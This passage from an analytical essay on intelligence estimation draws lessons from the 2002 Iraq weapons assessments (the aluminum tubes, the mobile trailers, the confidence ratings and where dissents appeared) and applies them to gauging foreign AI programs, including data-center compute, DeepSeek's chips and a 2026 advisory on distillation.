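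Better spin tests would not have settled what the tubes were for. Every agency already accepted that Iraq could turn them into centrifuge rotors with enough work. A tube made for a rocket spins as well as an identical tube made for a centrifuge, so even a perfect test result would have been equally likely whichever use Iraq intended.

Checking the rocket's specifications was a more useful test. Iraq had copied its 81 mm rocket from an Italian model, the Medusa, whose casing has the same alloy and dimensions as the tubes. One CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency rejected this in early September 2002 on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The centrifuge analyst told the Senate committee that he had twice asked a foreign government about the rocket and learned nothing. Neither the CIA nor the DIA had the specifications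 until well after the invasion.

Inspectors also visited the factory in early 2003. The IAEA found 13,000 finished rockets there, made from older tubes of the same kind. Many spare tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq now wanted a protective coating on new ones. An engineer said that his ministry had told him to improve the rockets without redesigning them, so he had tightened the tolerances. Inspectors matched each change he had requested to a later purchase order. The CIA had dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story, but the years of internal paperwork and the 13,000 rockets made that unlikely.

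The people who knew most about each use of the tubes had little influence on the result. The Army center's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket and had not read the Energy Department's papers on it. On September 16, 2002, the CIA gave another team of contractors a stack of its own material. The team did not speak to the Energy Department, and the next day it delivered a report supporting the CIA's view. The agencies then settled the majority position by something close to a vote. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), about ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won with the support of the DIA, the National Security Agency and several military services. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, therefore had as much weight as the Energy Department, which develops America's centrifuges.

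The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, and found no sign of a program to design an 81 mm centrifuge. The former head of Iraq's enrichment program told the group that building one would have been impractical. Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminum shafts, which were a better size for centrifuge rotors, but was using them to help make rockets.

Shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality, Iraqi-made tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad, so it is doubtful that the rockets needed such precision. The group attributed the continued attempts to buy precise tubes to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of a demanding boss. This explanation is plausible, though it would have sounded like an excuse in 2002.

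### More pictures, more trucks

Analysts took tanker trucks in satellite pictures of ammunition depots as a sign of renewed chemical weapons production. The trucks appeared in growing numbers from March 2002.

In the same month, the United States had started photographing suspected weapons sites much more often. Its coverage of Iraqi weapons targets more than doubled over 2001 and 2002, and not all the analysts knew about the increase. Satellites had not regularly photographed Musayyib, the most suspect depot, before the change, so analysts had no record of what a normal month there looked like.

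Suppose a truck of this type is at a depot one day in five. A satellite that photographs the depot five times one month and 20 times the next will catch the truck about once the first month and about four times the second. The sightings quadruple although nothing at the depot has changed. An analyst who divides the sightings by the pictures taken gets about 20% in both months.

Even a correct count would not have shown what the trucks were carrying. They could have been there to supply water or fight fires. After the war, the agency that interprets satellite images reexamined Musayyib, using accounts from the site's former commanders, and concluded that the activity it had seen was ordinary maintenance and supply work.

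### The trailers

On April 19, 2003, coalition forces took custody of an unusual trailer at a Kurdish checkpoint in northern Iraq. *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility* (Rhem, 2003) reported the Pentagon's announcement that American and British experts could see no use for it except making biological weapons, though they had found no trace of such weapons. In early May, troops found a second trailer in Mosul, which had been looted.

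In a report sent from Iraq on May 27, a fact-finding team unanimously rejected any connection between the trailers and biological weapons. The next day the CIA and the DIA published the opposite conclusion in *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), which called germ production "the only consistent, logical purpose" for the vehicles. The paper set photographs of one trailer beside the drawings from Powell's speech, which were based on Curveball's descriptions.

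Iraqi scientists had said that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, which artillery units release to measure the wind. The two agencies accepted that the trailers could do this, but called it a cover story. According to DefenceTalk, the CIA argued that Iraq had never declared the trailers to inspectors, though it would have risked nothing by declaring a hydrogen plant. The CIA was right to compare how Iraq would behave under each explanation, but its argument was weak because Iraq was often secretive about harmless things. Britain had also reportedly sold Iraq an artillery balloon system in the 1980s, which was a good reason to take the balloon explanation seriously.

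The Institute for Science and International Security objected at the time that the finding relied on eliminating other explanations. Elimination works only if investigators have thought of every alternative and have real evidence against each. By August, most of the DIA's own engineering experts thought the equipment was most likely meant for making hydrogen, officials said in a news report summarized by OODA Loop (2003).

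### Comparing the two explanations

In each case, analysts found that what they saw was consistent with the use they feared, but gave much less thought to whether it fit that use better than a harmless one. The tubes could be made into rotors, tankers had once accompanied chemical weapons, and the trailers had tanks and pipes that might be used to grow bacteria. None of this is strong evidence if rocket factories, ammunition depots and artillery units would have the same equipment.

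Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that an Iraqi centrifuge program had a 5% chance of ordering tubes of exactly this size, alloy and wall thickness, since many other rotors were possible and most were better. Suppose a program to make more of Iraq's existing rockets had a 90% chance of ordering them. The likelihood ratio is then 18 to 1 in favor of rockets. An analyst who was 80% sure the tubes were for centrifuges before considering their specifications should drop to about 18%.

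Showing that these tubes were not meant for centrifuges would not have shown that Iraq had no nuclear program. Iraq would have been buying rocket tubes with or without one, so the order should have barely changed analysts' confidence that a program existed. Instead, it was the main reason most of the agencies changed their minds.

### What an AI program looks like from outside

Nearly everything a foreign government can see of an AI program has an ordinary commercial use. Sales records and customs data give some idea of how many chips a country has bought, though smuggling makes the count uncertain. Satellites can photograph a data center under construction and the substation that will power it. The cooling equipment is especially informative because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the fans that remove it are usually on the roof or beside the building.

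Epoch AI, the research institute behind the capabilities index, used this approach to build a public database of the largest AI data centers, launched in November 2025. Its researchers combine satellite images with building permits and company announcements. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. Epoch warns that the true cooling capacity could be up to twice its estimate or as little as half, partly because nobody can see how fast the fans turn. At launch the database covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Most of its sites were in the United States, where permits are public, so estimates for a secretive Chinese project would probably be less accurate.

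The uncertainty grows when an analyst uses a building to estimate the size of a training run. Suppose the analyst estimates from a site's fans that it can support 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment. The site could then run about 70,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could do about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Allowing for Epoch's factor of two gives a range from 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26. But the owner might be using only a tenth of the chips for training and the rest to answer customers' questions, which lowers the bottom of the range to 1.1 × 10^25 and makes the highest figure 40 times the lowest.

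Whether this range is good enough depends on the threshold. The whole range is far above 10^24 FLOP, so the pictures would show that the site could exceed a limit set there. They could not show that it had exceeded any limit. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and the owner had to keep serving its customers, the pictures would not show even whether the site could exceed it.

Power use over time might help to distinguish training from serving customers. Customer demand rises and falls with the working day, while a large training run draws power steadily for weeks. A government that could measure a site's heat or electricity use hour by hour might see the difference. However, companies can train at night on chips that customers use by day. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to generate enormous numbers of answers, which uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers does. No measurement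 of the building would show how efficient the laboratory's methods were or what an unreleased model could do.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about $5.6 million. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, for China after the United States banned sales of the H100 there. Selling the H800 to China was legal until October 2023.

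In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not discuss them because of the export controls. A week later the research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000, but its figure covered the whole family of chips that includes the H100. It thought about 10,000 were H800s, about 10,000 were H100s, and many of the rest were H20s, a weaker model that was still legal to sell to China. The two totals may not have been independent, because the founder of SemiAnalysis had posted a figure of over 50,000 online two months before Wang spoke.

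DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 chips covered one training run, while Wang and SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had 50,000 in total. Much of the public argument treated these as conflicting estimates of the same thing. DeepSeek had said that its $5.6 million cost figure left out earlier research and experiments. If all 50,000 chips were as fast as the 2,048 and ran for as long, they could have done about 24 times as much training. An analyst who confused the two chip counts would have badly misjudged either DeepSeek's resources or the efficiency of its methods.

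The dispute over which type of chip DeepSeek had used continued in June 2025, when an unnamed American official told Reuters that the company had obtained "large volumes" of H100s despite the ban. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both had a stake in the dispute, since the official was defending export controls and Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China. That September, in a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek disclosed that it had used 512 H800s for the further training that produced its reasoning model, R1. It also acknowledged that it owned A100s, an older chip that the ban also covered, and had used them for preparatory experiments. Its affiliated hedge fund had bought thousands of A100s before the ban, so owning them did not show that DeepSeek had smuggled anything.

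These disclosures show what DeepSeek says it used for particular models, but not how many chips it had in total or whether any were illegal H100s. The company had an obvious reason not to mention illegal chips, and the journal's reviewers, who could check its methods, had no way to count its hardware.

### Looking for differences

An agency that suspects a Chinese data center could start by finding out what a harmless one looks like, a step the CIA skipped. It could mix pictures and power readings from the suspect site with those from ordinary commercial sites of similar size, then ask engineers who run data centers to pick out the odd one, without telling them which site is under suspicion. If they cannot, the pictures and power readings are not evidence of anything unusual.

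The agency should also record how hard it has been looking. If the United States buys twice as many pictures of Chinese industrial parks next year, it will find more data centers even if China builds none. Satellite companies keep old images, so analysts can usually check when a newly discovered building first appeared, and some will turn out to be several years old.

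## Stating confidence and reporting dissent

An official deciding what to do about a rival's aluminum tubes or data centers usually reads only a few pages of the analysts' conclusions. Those pages need to state how likely each claim is, how good the evidence is, and which agencies disagree. In 2002 the American agencies did some of this in the classified Estimate and much less in the version they gave the public.

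### The ratings in the Estimate

The key judgments ended with a list of confidence levels. The first two columns below follow the text in the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, and the third is based on the Iraq Survey Group's findings.

| Confidence | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High | Iraq is continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, and expanding some of them | True only of missiles |
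| High | The agencies are not detecting parts of these programs | Iraq hid some missile research and small laboratories, but no large weapons program |
| High | Iraq possesses banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | True only of missiles, apart from a few old chemical munitions |
| High | Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within months to a year of getting enough weapons-grade material | Never tested |
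| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon, and too little material for one, but will likely have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | The first part was right, but Iraq had no program that could have produced the weapon |
| Low | When Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda in desperation | He had no stockpile to use or share |

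Anyone who trusted these ratings would have relied most on the claims about chemical and biological weapons, which were wrong. The agencies were less confident in their correct judgment that Iraq had no nuclear weapon. They also gave single ratings to groups of claims with very different support. Iraq tested its missiles in the open, while nobody had seen the nerve agent it was said to have, yet a single "high confidence" rating covered the claims about both.

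Near the top of the key judgments, the agencies wrote that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's programs, yet they expressed high confidence that they were missing parts of those programs (the second rating in the table). Analysts can only be that sure they have missed something if they are already sure it exists, so the rating mostly reflected their prior belief.

The agencies did not define their confidence levels, according to a study by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence officers. They also gave no probability for the main claim. They wrote "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" in their second sentence, without a "probably". Without a definition or a probability, a reader would naturally have taken "high confidence" to mean "almost certain".

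### Where the dissents appeared

INR's dissent on the nuclear program had its own section at the end of the key judgments. The Energy Department's disagreement about the tubes was in parentheses after the majority's argument. The Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance dissented on the drones. He did not think Iraq was developing them mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents, because the new model was small and looked more suitable for reconnaissance. His objection was in a sub-point under a warning that the drones could threaten the United States.

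INR's other dissent was much harder to find. The claim that Iraq was vigorously trying to buy uranium was on page 24 of the Estimate. INR's view that the claims about uranium from Africa were "highly dubious" was on page 84, in an annex about aluminum tubes. Someone who read only the uranium passage would not have known that any agency doubted it.

The Energy Department had the government's centrifuge experts, and the Air Force flew drones of its own. Readers needed to know this to weigh their objections, but the key judgments did not mention it.

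### The public paper

About a week before Congress voted, the CIA published an unclassified paper based on the Estimate. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts in *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (Carnegie Endowment, 2004) and found that the CIA had deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings.

| Subject | Classified Estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", which it could deliver "potentially against the US Homeland" |
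| Chemical weapons | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" |
| Nuclear program | Iraq is rebuilding it "in the view of most agencies", with INR's dissent attached | "Most analysts" hold this view, with no mention of INR |

The change from "most agencies" to "most analysts" may have misled readers more than the omission of "we judge". A whole bureau of the State Department had rejected the nuclear judgment, but "most analysts" suggests that only a few individuals disagreed with their colleagues. The public paper gave the dissenters' reasons only once, did not name the Energy Department or the Air Force, and left out the list of confidence levels.

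Another omission was the judgment that Saddam seemed, for the time being, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because they would strengthen the case for war. Tenet released that judgment a few days later in a letter to the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, so members of Congress had it before they voted.

Some of the cuts made Iraq look less dangerous. For example, the CIA dropped the claims that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and that much of its chemical stockpile was new. Mathews and Miller nevertheless thought the public paper made the agencies seem far more certain and united than they were. That seems right, because the other cuts removed the doubt from claims that stayed in the paper.

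Few people outside government could check any of this before the war. The White House released the key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion. When the National Security Archive requested the whole Estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text (*CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons*, National Security Archive, 2004). Nearly all of that text was already public.

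### The British dossier

Britain published its own dossier on September 24, 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for British ministers, had warned in March that intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy". Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the dossier's foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. He told Parliament the same day that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

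Lord Butler's committee concluded in 2004 that the judgments in the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond them. The committee considered it a serious weakness that the dossier did not explain how limited that intelligence was. Readers could therefore have believed that the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was.

The committee also criticized how the dossier presented the 45-minute claim about Iraq's weapons. The intelligence officials who handled the report thought it referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier omitted this, and some newspapers took the claim to mean missiles that could hit British bases in Cyprus. Stating a confidence level would not have prevented that misunderstanding, because readers did not know which weapons the claim was about.

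### Probability and confidence

The probability of a claim is how likely it is to be true, and confidence is how well grounded that probability is. Suppose two analysts each estimate that a company's public statements about its training runs are accurate 60% of the time. One has checked five statements and found three accurate, and the other has checked 500 and found 300 accurate. Then five more statements turn out to be false. The first analyst's estimate falls to 3 out of 10, or 30%, while the second's falls only to 300 out of 505, or about 59%. The second analyst had good reason to be more confident in the original 60% estimate.

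Probability and confidence are not completely separate. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but has low confidence in this judgment. It calls this combination nonsensical because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. In 2002 the agencies had weak evidence about Iraq's chemical stocks. They should have stated a lower probability or explained that their certainty came mostly from Iraq's past behavior.

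### The standards written after Iraq

The 2004 law that created the post of Director of National Intelligence also required agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The director's office, ODNI, turned this into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. In the revised version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts who express probability in words must use one of two sets of terms. This is the more familiar set:

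| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The agencies did so in 2002 when they wrote, under "moderate confidence", that Iraq was "likely" to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. Analysts must also state the assumptions a judgment depends on and what would follow if those were wrong, consider other explanations, and where appropriate list signs that would change their minds. They must tell the reader when agencies disagree significantly. An analyst following these rules would at least have had to write down the assumption that weapons Iraq could not account for still existed.

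The rules have been hard to apply. The 2007 directive did not define confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies then used different criteria. All emphasized the quality of sources, but only some considered how many assumptions a judgment needed or whether the rival might be deceiving them. Senior readers complained that they could not tell what the levels meant. Even after the 2015 revision, agencies kept issuing new guidance, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The university's researchers considered dropping confidence levels altogether.

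Each agency must also grade its own reports against the standards. *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (2019) questioned whether the grading method was reliable or valid. Marcoci and colleagues tested a similar method in *Better Together* (2019). Fifteen people graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria taken from the directive. Individual graders agreed poorly even after training, but groups' average grades were reliable. The researchers recommended at least three graders for each report, though three careful graders could still all approve a well-argued report that turned out to be wrong.

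### How readers understand the words

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates in the 1950s, learned by accident that people interpret the same probability words differently. A 1951 Estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Ten years later the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase meant a chance of about 30%, but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

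A fixed list of terms does not help much if readers never see it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the directive's terms. Without an explanation of the terms, people's interpretations matched the official ranges only 32% of the time. Letting them open the full table of terms made little difference. When the researchers printed the range in brackets after each term, the figure rose to 66%, though a third of the interpretations were still wrong. An agency could make this change in every report with almost no effort.

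### How accurate the forecasts are

Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. A Canadian unit did, and Mandel and Barnes (2014) used its data for an unusually large test in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had given numerical probabilities to their forecasts between 2005 and 2011. Outside experts determined what had happened in 1,514 cases.

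The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

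When the analysts erred, they were usually too cautious, especially on harder and more important questions. Events they gave a 75% chance happened closer to 90% of the time. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found that 2,013 forecasts made in words instead of numbers were very accurate and, again, too cautious. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found political experts to be overconfident and much less accurate, but *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) warned against comparing the two groups directly because they had answered different questions.

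We can learn little from these results about judgments like those on Iraq. The Canadian analysts made 3,881 judgments, and the main results cover only 39% of them. Mandel and Barnes left out explanations of past or current events, which would include a judgment about what the aluminum tubes were for. They also left out forecasts whose outcomes were unclear. The claim that Iraq had nerve agent was not a forecast, and without an invasion it might never have been possible to score it.

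A good average can also hide a few terrible mistakes. Suppose the Canadian unit had made ten more judgments, each giving a 90% chance that some country had a secret weapons program, and none of the programs existed. Its average Brier score would have worsened only from 0.074 to 0.079. An agency that wants to know how well it judges secret programs therefore has to score those judgments separately. It will have few cases and may wait years to learn whether it was right.

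### The advisory on Chinese AI companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six Chinese AI companies of copying from American models. Their alert, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. It recommends defenses to companies, so it shouldn't be expected to read like an Estimate. But it is also a public American judgment about how China's leading laboratories build their models, and it combines claims that need different evidence.

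The first claim, and the best supported, is that the companies collected answers from American models on a huge scale, in breach of the owners' terms. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported such campaigns in February. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI, and they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak evidence, because the advisory refers to billions of tokens of American output, while DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. But a small amount of well-chosen material can still improve a model a great deal, so the comparison doesn't refute the claim. To settle the question, the agencies would need to know how good the Chinese models would have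 been without the American output.

A third claim is that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. This is the only expression of probability in the advisory's executive summary, which presents its other claims as facts, with no confidence levels or dissents. If the agencies meant "likely" as Directive 203 defines it, they saw a 20% to 45% chance that Beijing did not know. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

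At least one of the advisory's lists of the American models each company used contains an error, although such detailed lists make the advisory look well sourced. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September. DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. It later updated both, so the agencies may have meant the updates and given the wrong period. The mistake does not show that DeepSeek was innocent, but anyone with a list of release dates could have caught it.

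China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" without addressing the details (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The ministry would probably have said this whether or not the accusations were true, so the denial is almost no evidence either way.

The disagreement missing from the executive summary appeared two months later in a Reuters article, which AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for the article. An American official told Reuters that Washington believed large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and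 model design. All three sources were anonymous, and the two who disagreed with Washington may have wanted to protect Chinese companies' reputations. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to distill American models.

The answer affects how dangerous a Chinese program might be. If distillation explains most of China's progress, its laboratories can follow American ones closely but may struggle to overtake them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in 2024 that heavy use of the technique could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. If China's own methods explain most of the progress, a Chinese laboratory could reach a dangerous threshold first. An official who read only that distillation was the "critical core" would not know this was disputed.

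### A model statement

The example below uses the research-automation threshold suggested earlier, for an imaginary Chinese laboratory. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | On March 1, 2027, did the laboratory hold a trained model that could plan and carry out most of a leading laboratory's research without human direction? |
| Probability | Unlikely (20–45%). The agencies' best single estimate is 30%. |
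| Confidence | Low. The main source is an engineer who left in October and did not test the model. A second report may come from the same person. |
| Main assumption | The laboratory's methods are no more than a year ahead of its published work. If they are two years ahead, the estimate rises to 55%. |
| Dissent | INR's estimate is 10%. It thinks the engineer described a model that runs experiments people have chosen. |
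| Evidence that would lower the estimate | Internal schedules showing that people still choose most of the experiments would lower it to 10%. |
| Evidence that would raise it | A matching account from someone who tested the model, and who has no link to the engineer, would raise it to 60%. |
| Not judged | Whether the Chinese government directs the work, and what it would do with such a model. |

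The last two estimates commit the agencies to likelihood ratios before the evidence arrives. A fall from 30% to 10% means the agencies think such schedules are about four times as probable if the laboratory has no such model as if it has one. If the schedules turn up and the estimate stays at 30%, the analysts will have to explain why. Before publishing the statement, the government could remove the description of the engineer to protect the source, but it should keep the low confidence rating and INR's 10%.

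## Separating the judgment from the policy it would support

In May 2002, four months before Congress asked for an Estimate, the White House ordered a public paper on Iraq's weapons from the National Intelligence Council, which writes Estimates. The council would normally have written a classified Estimate first and based the public paper on it, according to the Silberman-Robb Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). Instead, it had drafted the public paper by July, as Prados notes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*. Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that Vice President Dick Cheney also did not wait for the Estimate before stating publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones.

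The government was making its case before the agencies had agreed on what they believed. People still disagree about whether this changed the agencies' conclusions.

Politicization means bending intelligence judgments toward what policymakers want. It is direct when an official or a manager orders analysts to change a finding or bullies them into it. It is indirect when analysts adjust to signals about which findings are welcome, perhaps without noticing. An investigator could show direct politicization with a witness, or with a draft that changed after an official called. To show the indirect kind, the investigator would need a pattern, such as judgments that became firmer without new evidence, or managers who questioned unwelcome drafts more closely than welcome ones.

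### What analysts told the inquiries

In 2004, the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to pressure analysts into changing their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The Silberman-Robb Commission questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them denied changing a judgment for political reasons. A former head of INR told the commission that policymakers "never once applied any pressure" for a particular answer. That testimony is valuable because INR had rejected the nuclear judgment and so would have been an obvious target for pressure. The commission also interviewed several policymakers, but it was authorized to ask only how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments.

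Paul Pillar, the senior analyst for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, made the opposing case in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006). In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he complained that the inquiries had basically asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms, and the analysts had unsurprisingly said no.

Suppose there was a 90% chance that at least one analyst would have told an inquiry about pressure if officials had given orders, but only a 10% chance if officials had just made their wishes obvious. An investigator assesses the two possibilities separately and initially gives each a 50% chance. After learning that nobody complained, the investigator lowers the probability of orders to about 9%, but the probability of indirect pressure only to about 47%. The analysts' denials are therefore good evidence against direct politicization but weak evidence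 against indirect pressure.

In *The Perils of Politicization*, Pillar describes how indirect pressure works. Analysts know what officials want because they hear their speeches and see how they react to earlier reports. Managers who expect trouble over an unwelcome draft ask tougher questions about it and send it back more often. Officials can also skew the overall picture by repeatedly asking about one possibility, because the agencies then produce a lot of material on it and little on the alternatives.

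Uneven review can greatly skew what gets published, even if no analyst changes a judgment. Suppose officials want alarming assessments, and analysts write ten drafts that are mistakenly alarming and ten that are mistakenly reassuring. If reviewers catch 30% of the alarming mistakes and 80% of the reassuring ones, they will publish seven alarming mistakes and two reassuring ones.

The commission found some of this behavior but blamed it on poor management and bureaucratic inertia. Analysts at the CIA's weapons center described managers who rewarded judgments that fit the consensus and discouraged others. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* similarly argues that Pillar's own account shows pressure coming from inside the agencies. Pillar answers that managers treated judgments unevenly because they wanted to avoid displeasing policymakers. An April 2004 survey gives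 the commission's view some support, since it suggests that conformity was an ordinary problem at the agency and no worse among the people who had worked on Iraq. At the weapons center, 17% of analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23% in the CIA's analytic branch as a whole.

Other evidence in the same report is harder to explain without politics. The Energy Department doubted that the aluminum tubes were for centrifuges but still agreed that Iraq was "reconstituting" its nuclear program. Its analysts denied that anyone had pressured them, yet one told the commission that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and disagree. In late 2003 an analyst who had found that Curveball was lying pressed for a correction. The office director accused the analyst of "making waves". The analyst had to leave the weapons center, as did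 a colleague who wanted to reassess Iraq's chemical program. According to a former analyst at the center, managers worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leaders and to "downtown", meaning Washington policymakers.

The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) treats the removal of these analysts as a clear case of politics overriding analysis. The removal is at least good evidence that politics slowed the correction of the agencies' mistake, but it cannot explain the mistake itself, which the agencies made before the war.

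### Testing the explanation against the dates

Carnegie also argues that bad management alone cannot explain the change in 2002, because the same managers used the same methods from 1998 to 2001 and produced more cautious estimates. In a 2011 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, political scientist Joshua Rovner similarly argues that pressure began in the summer of 2002. His best example is the chemical stockpile. No earlier estimate had put it above 100 tons, and the new maximum of 500 tons was based on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War, not on new information.

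The Army's ground intelligence center still believed in the old range of 10 to 100 tons, but the Estimate did not mention this. Two of its analysts thought the omission was deliberate. The commission rejected the accusation because the center had passed up several opportunities to record a dissent, including two meetings in the last week of September. The analysts may not have felt strongly enough to object, or may have sensed that an objection would be unwelcome.

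But the evidence had also changed. Curveball's reports arrived in 2000 and 2001, and the tanker trucks appeared in 2002. The CIA first linked the tubes to centrifuges in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks and more than a year before the pressure that Rovner describes. In June 2001 it was still considering other uses, but by December it was telling senior officials that it believed the tubes were for centrifuges.

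Foreign intelligence services provide the strongest evidence against a political explanation. August Hanning, the head of Germany's BND, told The New Yorker in early 2002 that Iraq would have an atomic bomb in three years. Germany's government opposed the war, so it had no reason to want that answer. Jervis made the same argument about the services of other countries that opposed the war, though Thomas Powers disputed it. The services were not fully independent, since they exchanged information and the Americans got Curveball's reports from the Germans. According to Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, President Jacques Chirac of France doubted that Iraq had the weapons and said that intelligence services sometimes "intoxicate each other". Shared reports could spread a mistake between allies, but White House pressure could not easily explain the German judgment.

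Pillar concedes much of this. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that without political influence the basic judgments about Iraq's weapons would probably have been the same, though their wording, caveats and emphasis would have differed. The commission also quotes the holder of Pillar's post, who said a "zeitgeist" affected analysts but doubted that they could have reached a different conclusion from the available intelligence. The two camps therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Rovner gives pressure a larger role. He thinks it produced exaggerated judgments and then discouraged the agencies from revising them. An agency that changes a published judgment has to admit a mistake publicly.

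The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that many analysts told the Senate committee they had felt pressure over possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, especially from the Defense Department. Officials repeatedly sent them back to old reports to look for connections they might have missed. Despite this pressure, the agencies never concluded that Iraq and al-Qaeda had anything like an alliance. Their worst mistakes were about Iraq's weapons, a subject on which analysts reported no pressure.

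Pillar replies that an agency can take on only so many disputes, and that the one over al-Qaeda left analysts less willing to have another over weapons. This is plausible but hard to test. A simpler explanation is that analysts noticed pressure when it went against what they believed. Most of them already agreed with the officials about weapons, so they had little to resist.

| Error | Could pressure explain it? |
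|---|---|
| Believing that Iraq still had some chemical weapons | Hardly. The belief dated from the 1990s. |
| Concluding that the tubes were for centrifuges | Not at first. It may help explain why the CIA later did so little to check. |
| Raising the maximum chemical stockpile to 500 tons | Partly. Analysts had also misread the tanker trucks. |
| The Energy Department's agreement on "reconstituting" | Probably in part, judging by its own analyst's remark. |
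| Trusting Curveball | Not at first. It helps explain the delay in admitting the mistake. |
| Dropping hedges from the public paper | Probably in part, since the White House had ordered the paper. |

### What officials did with the intelligence

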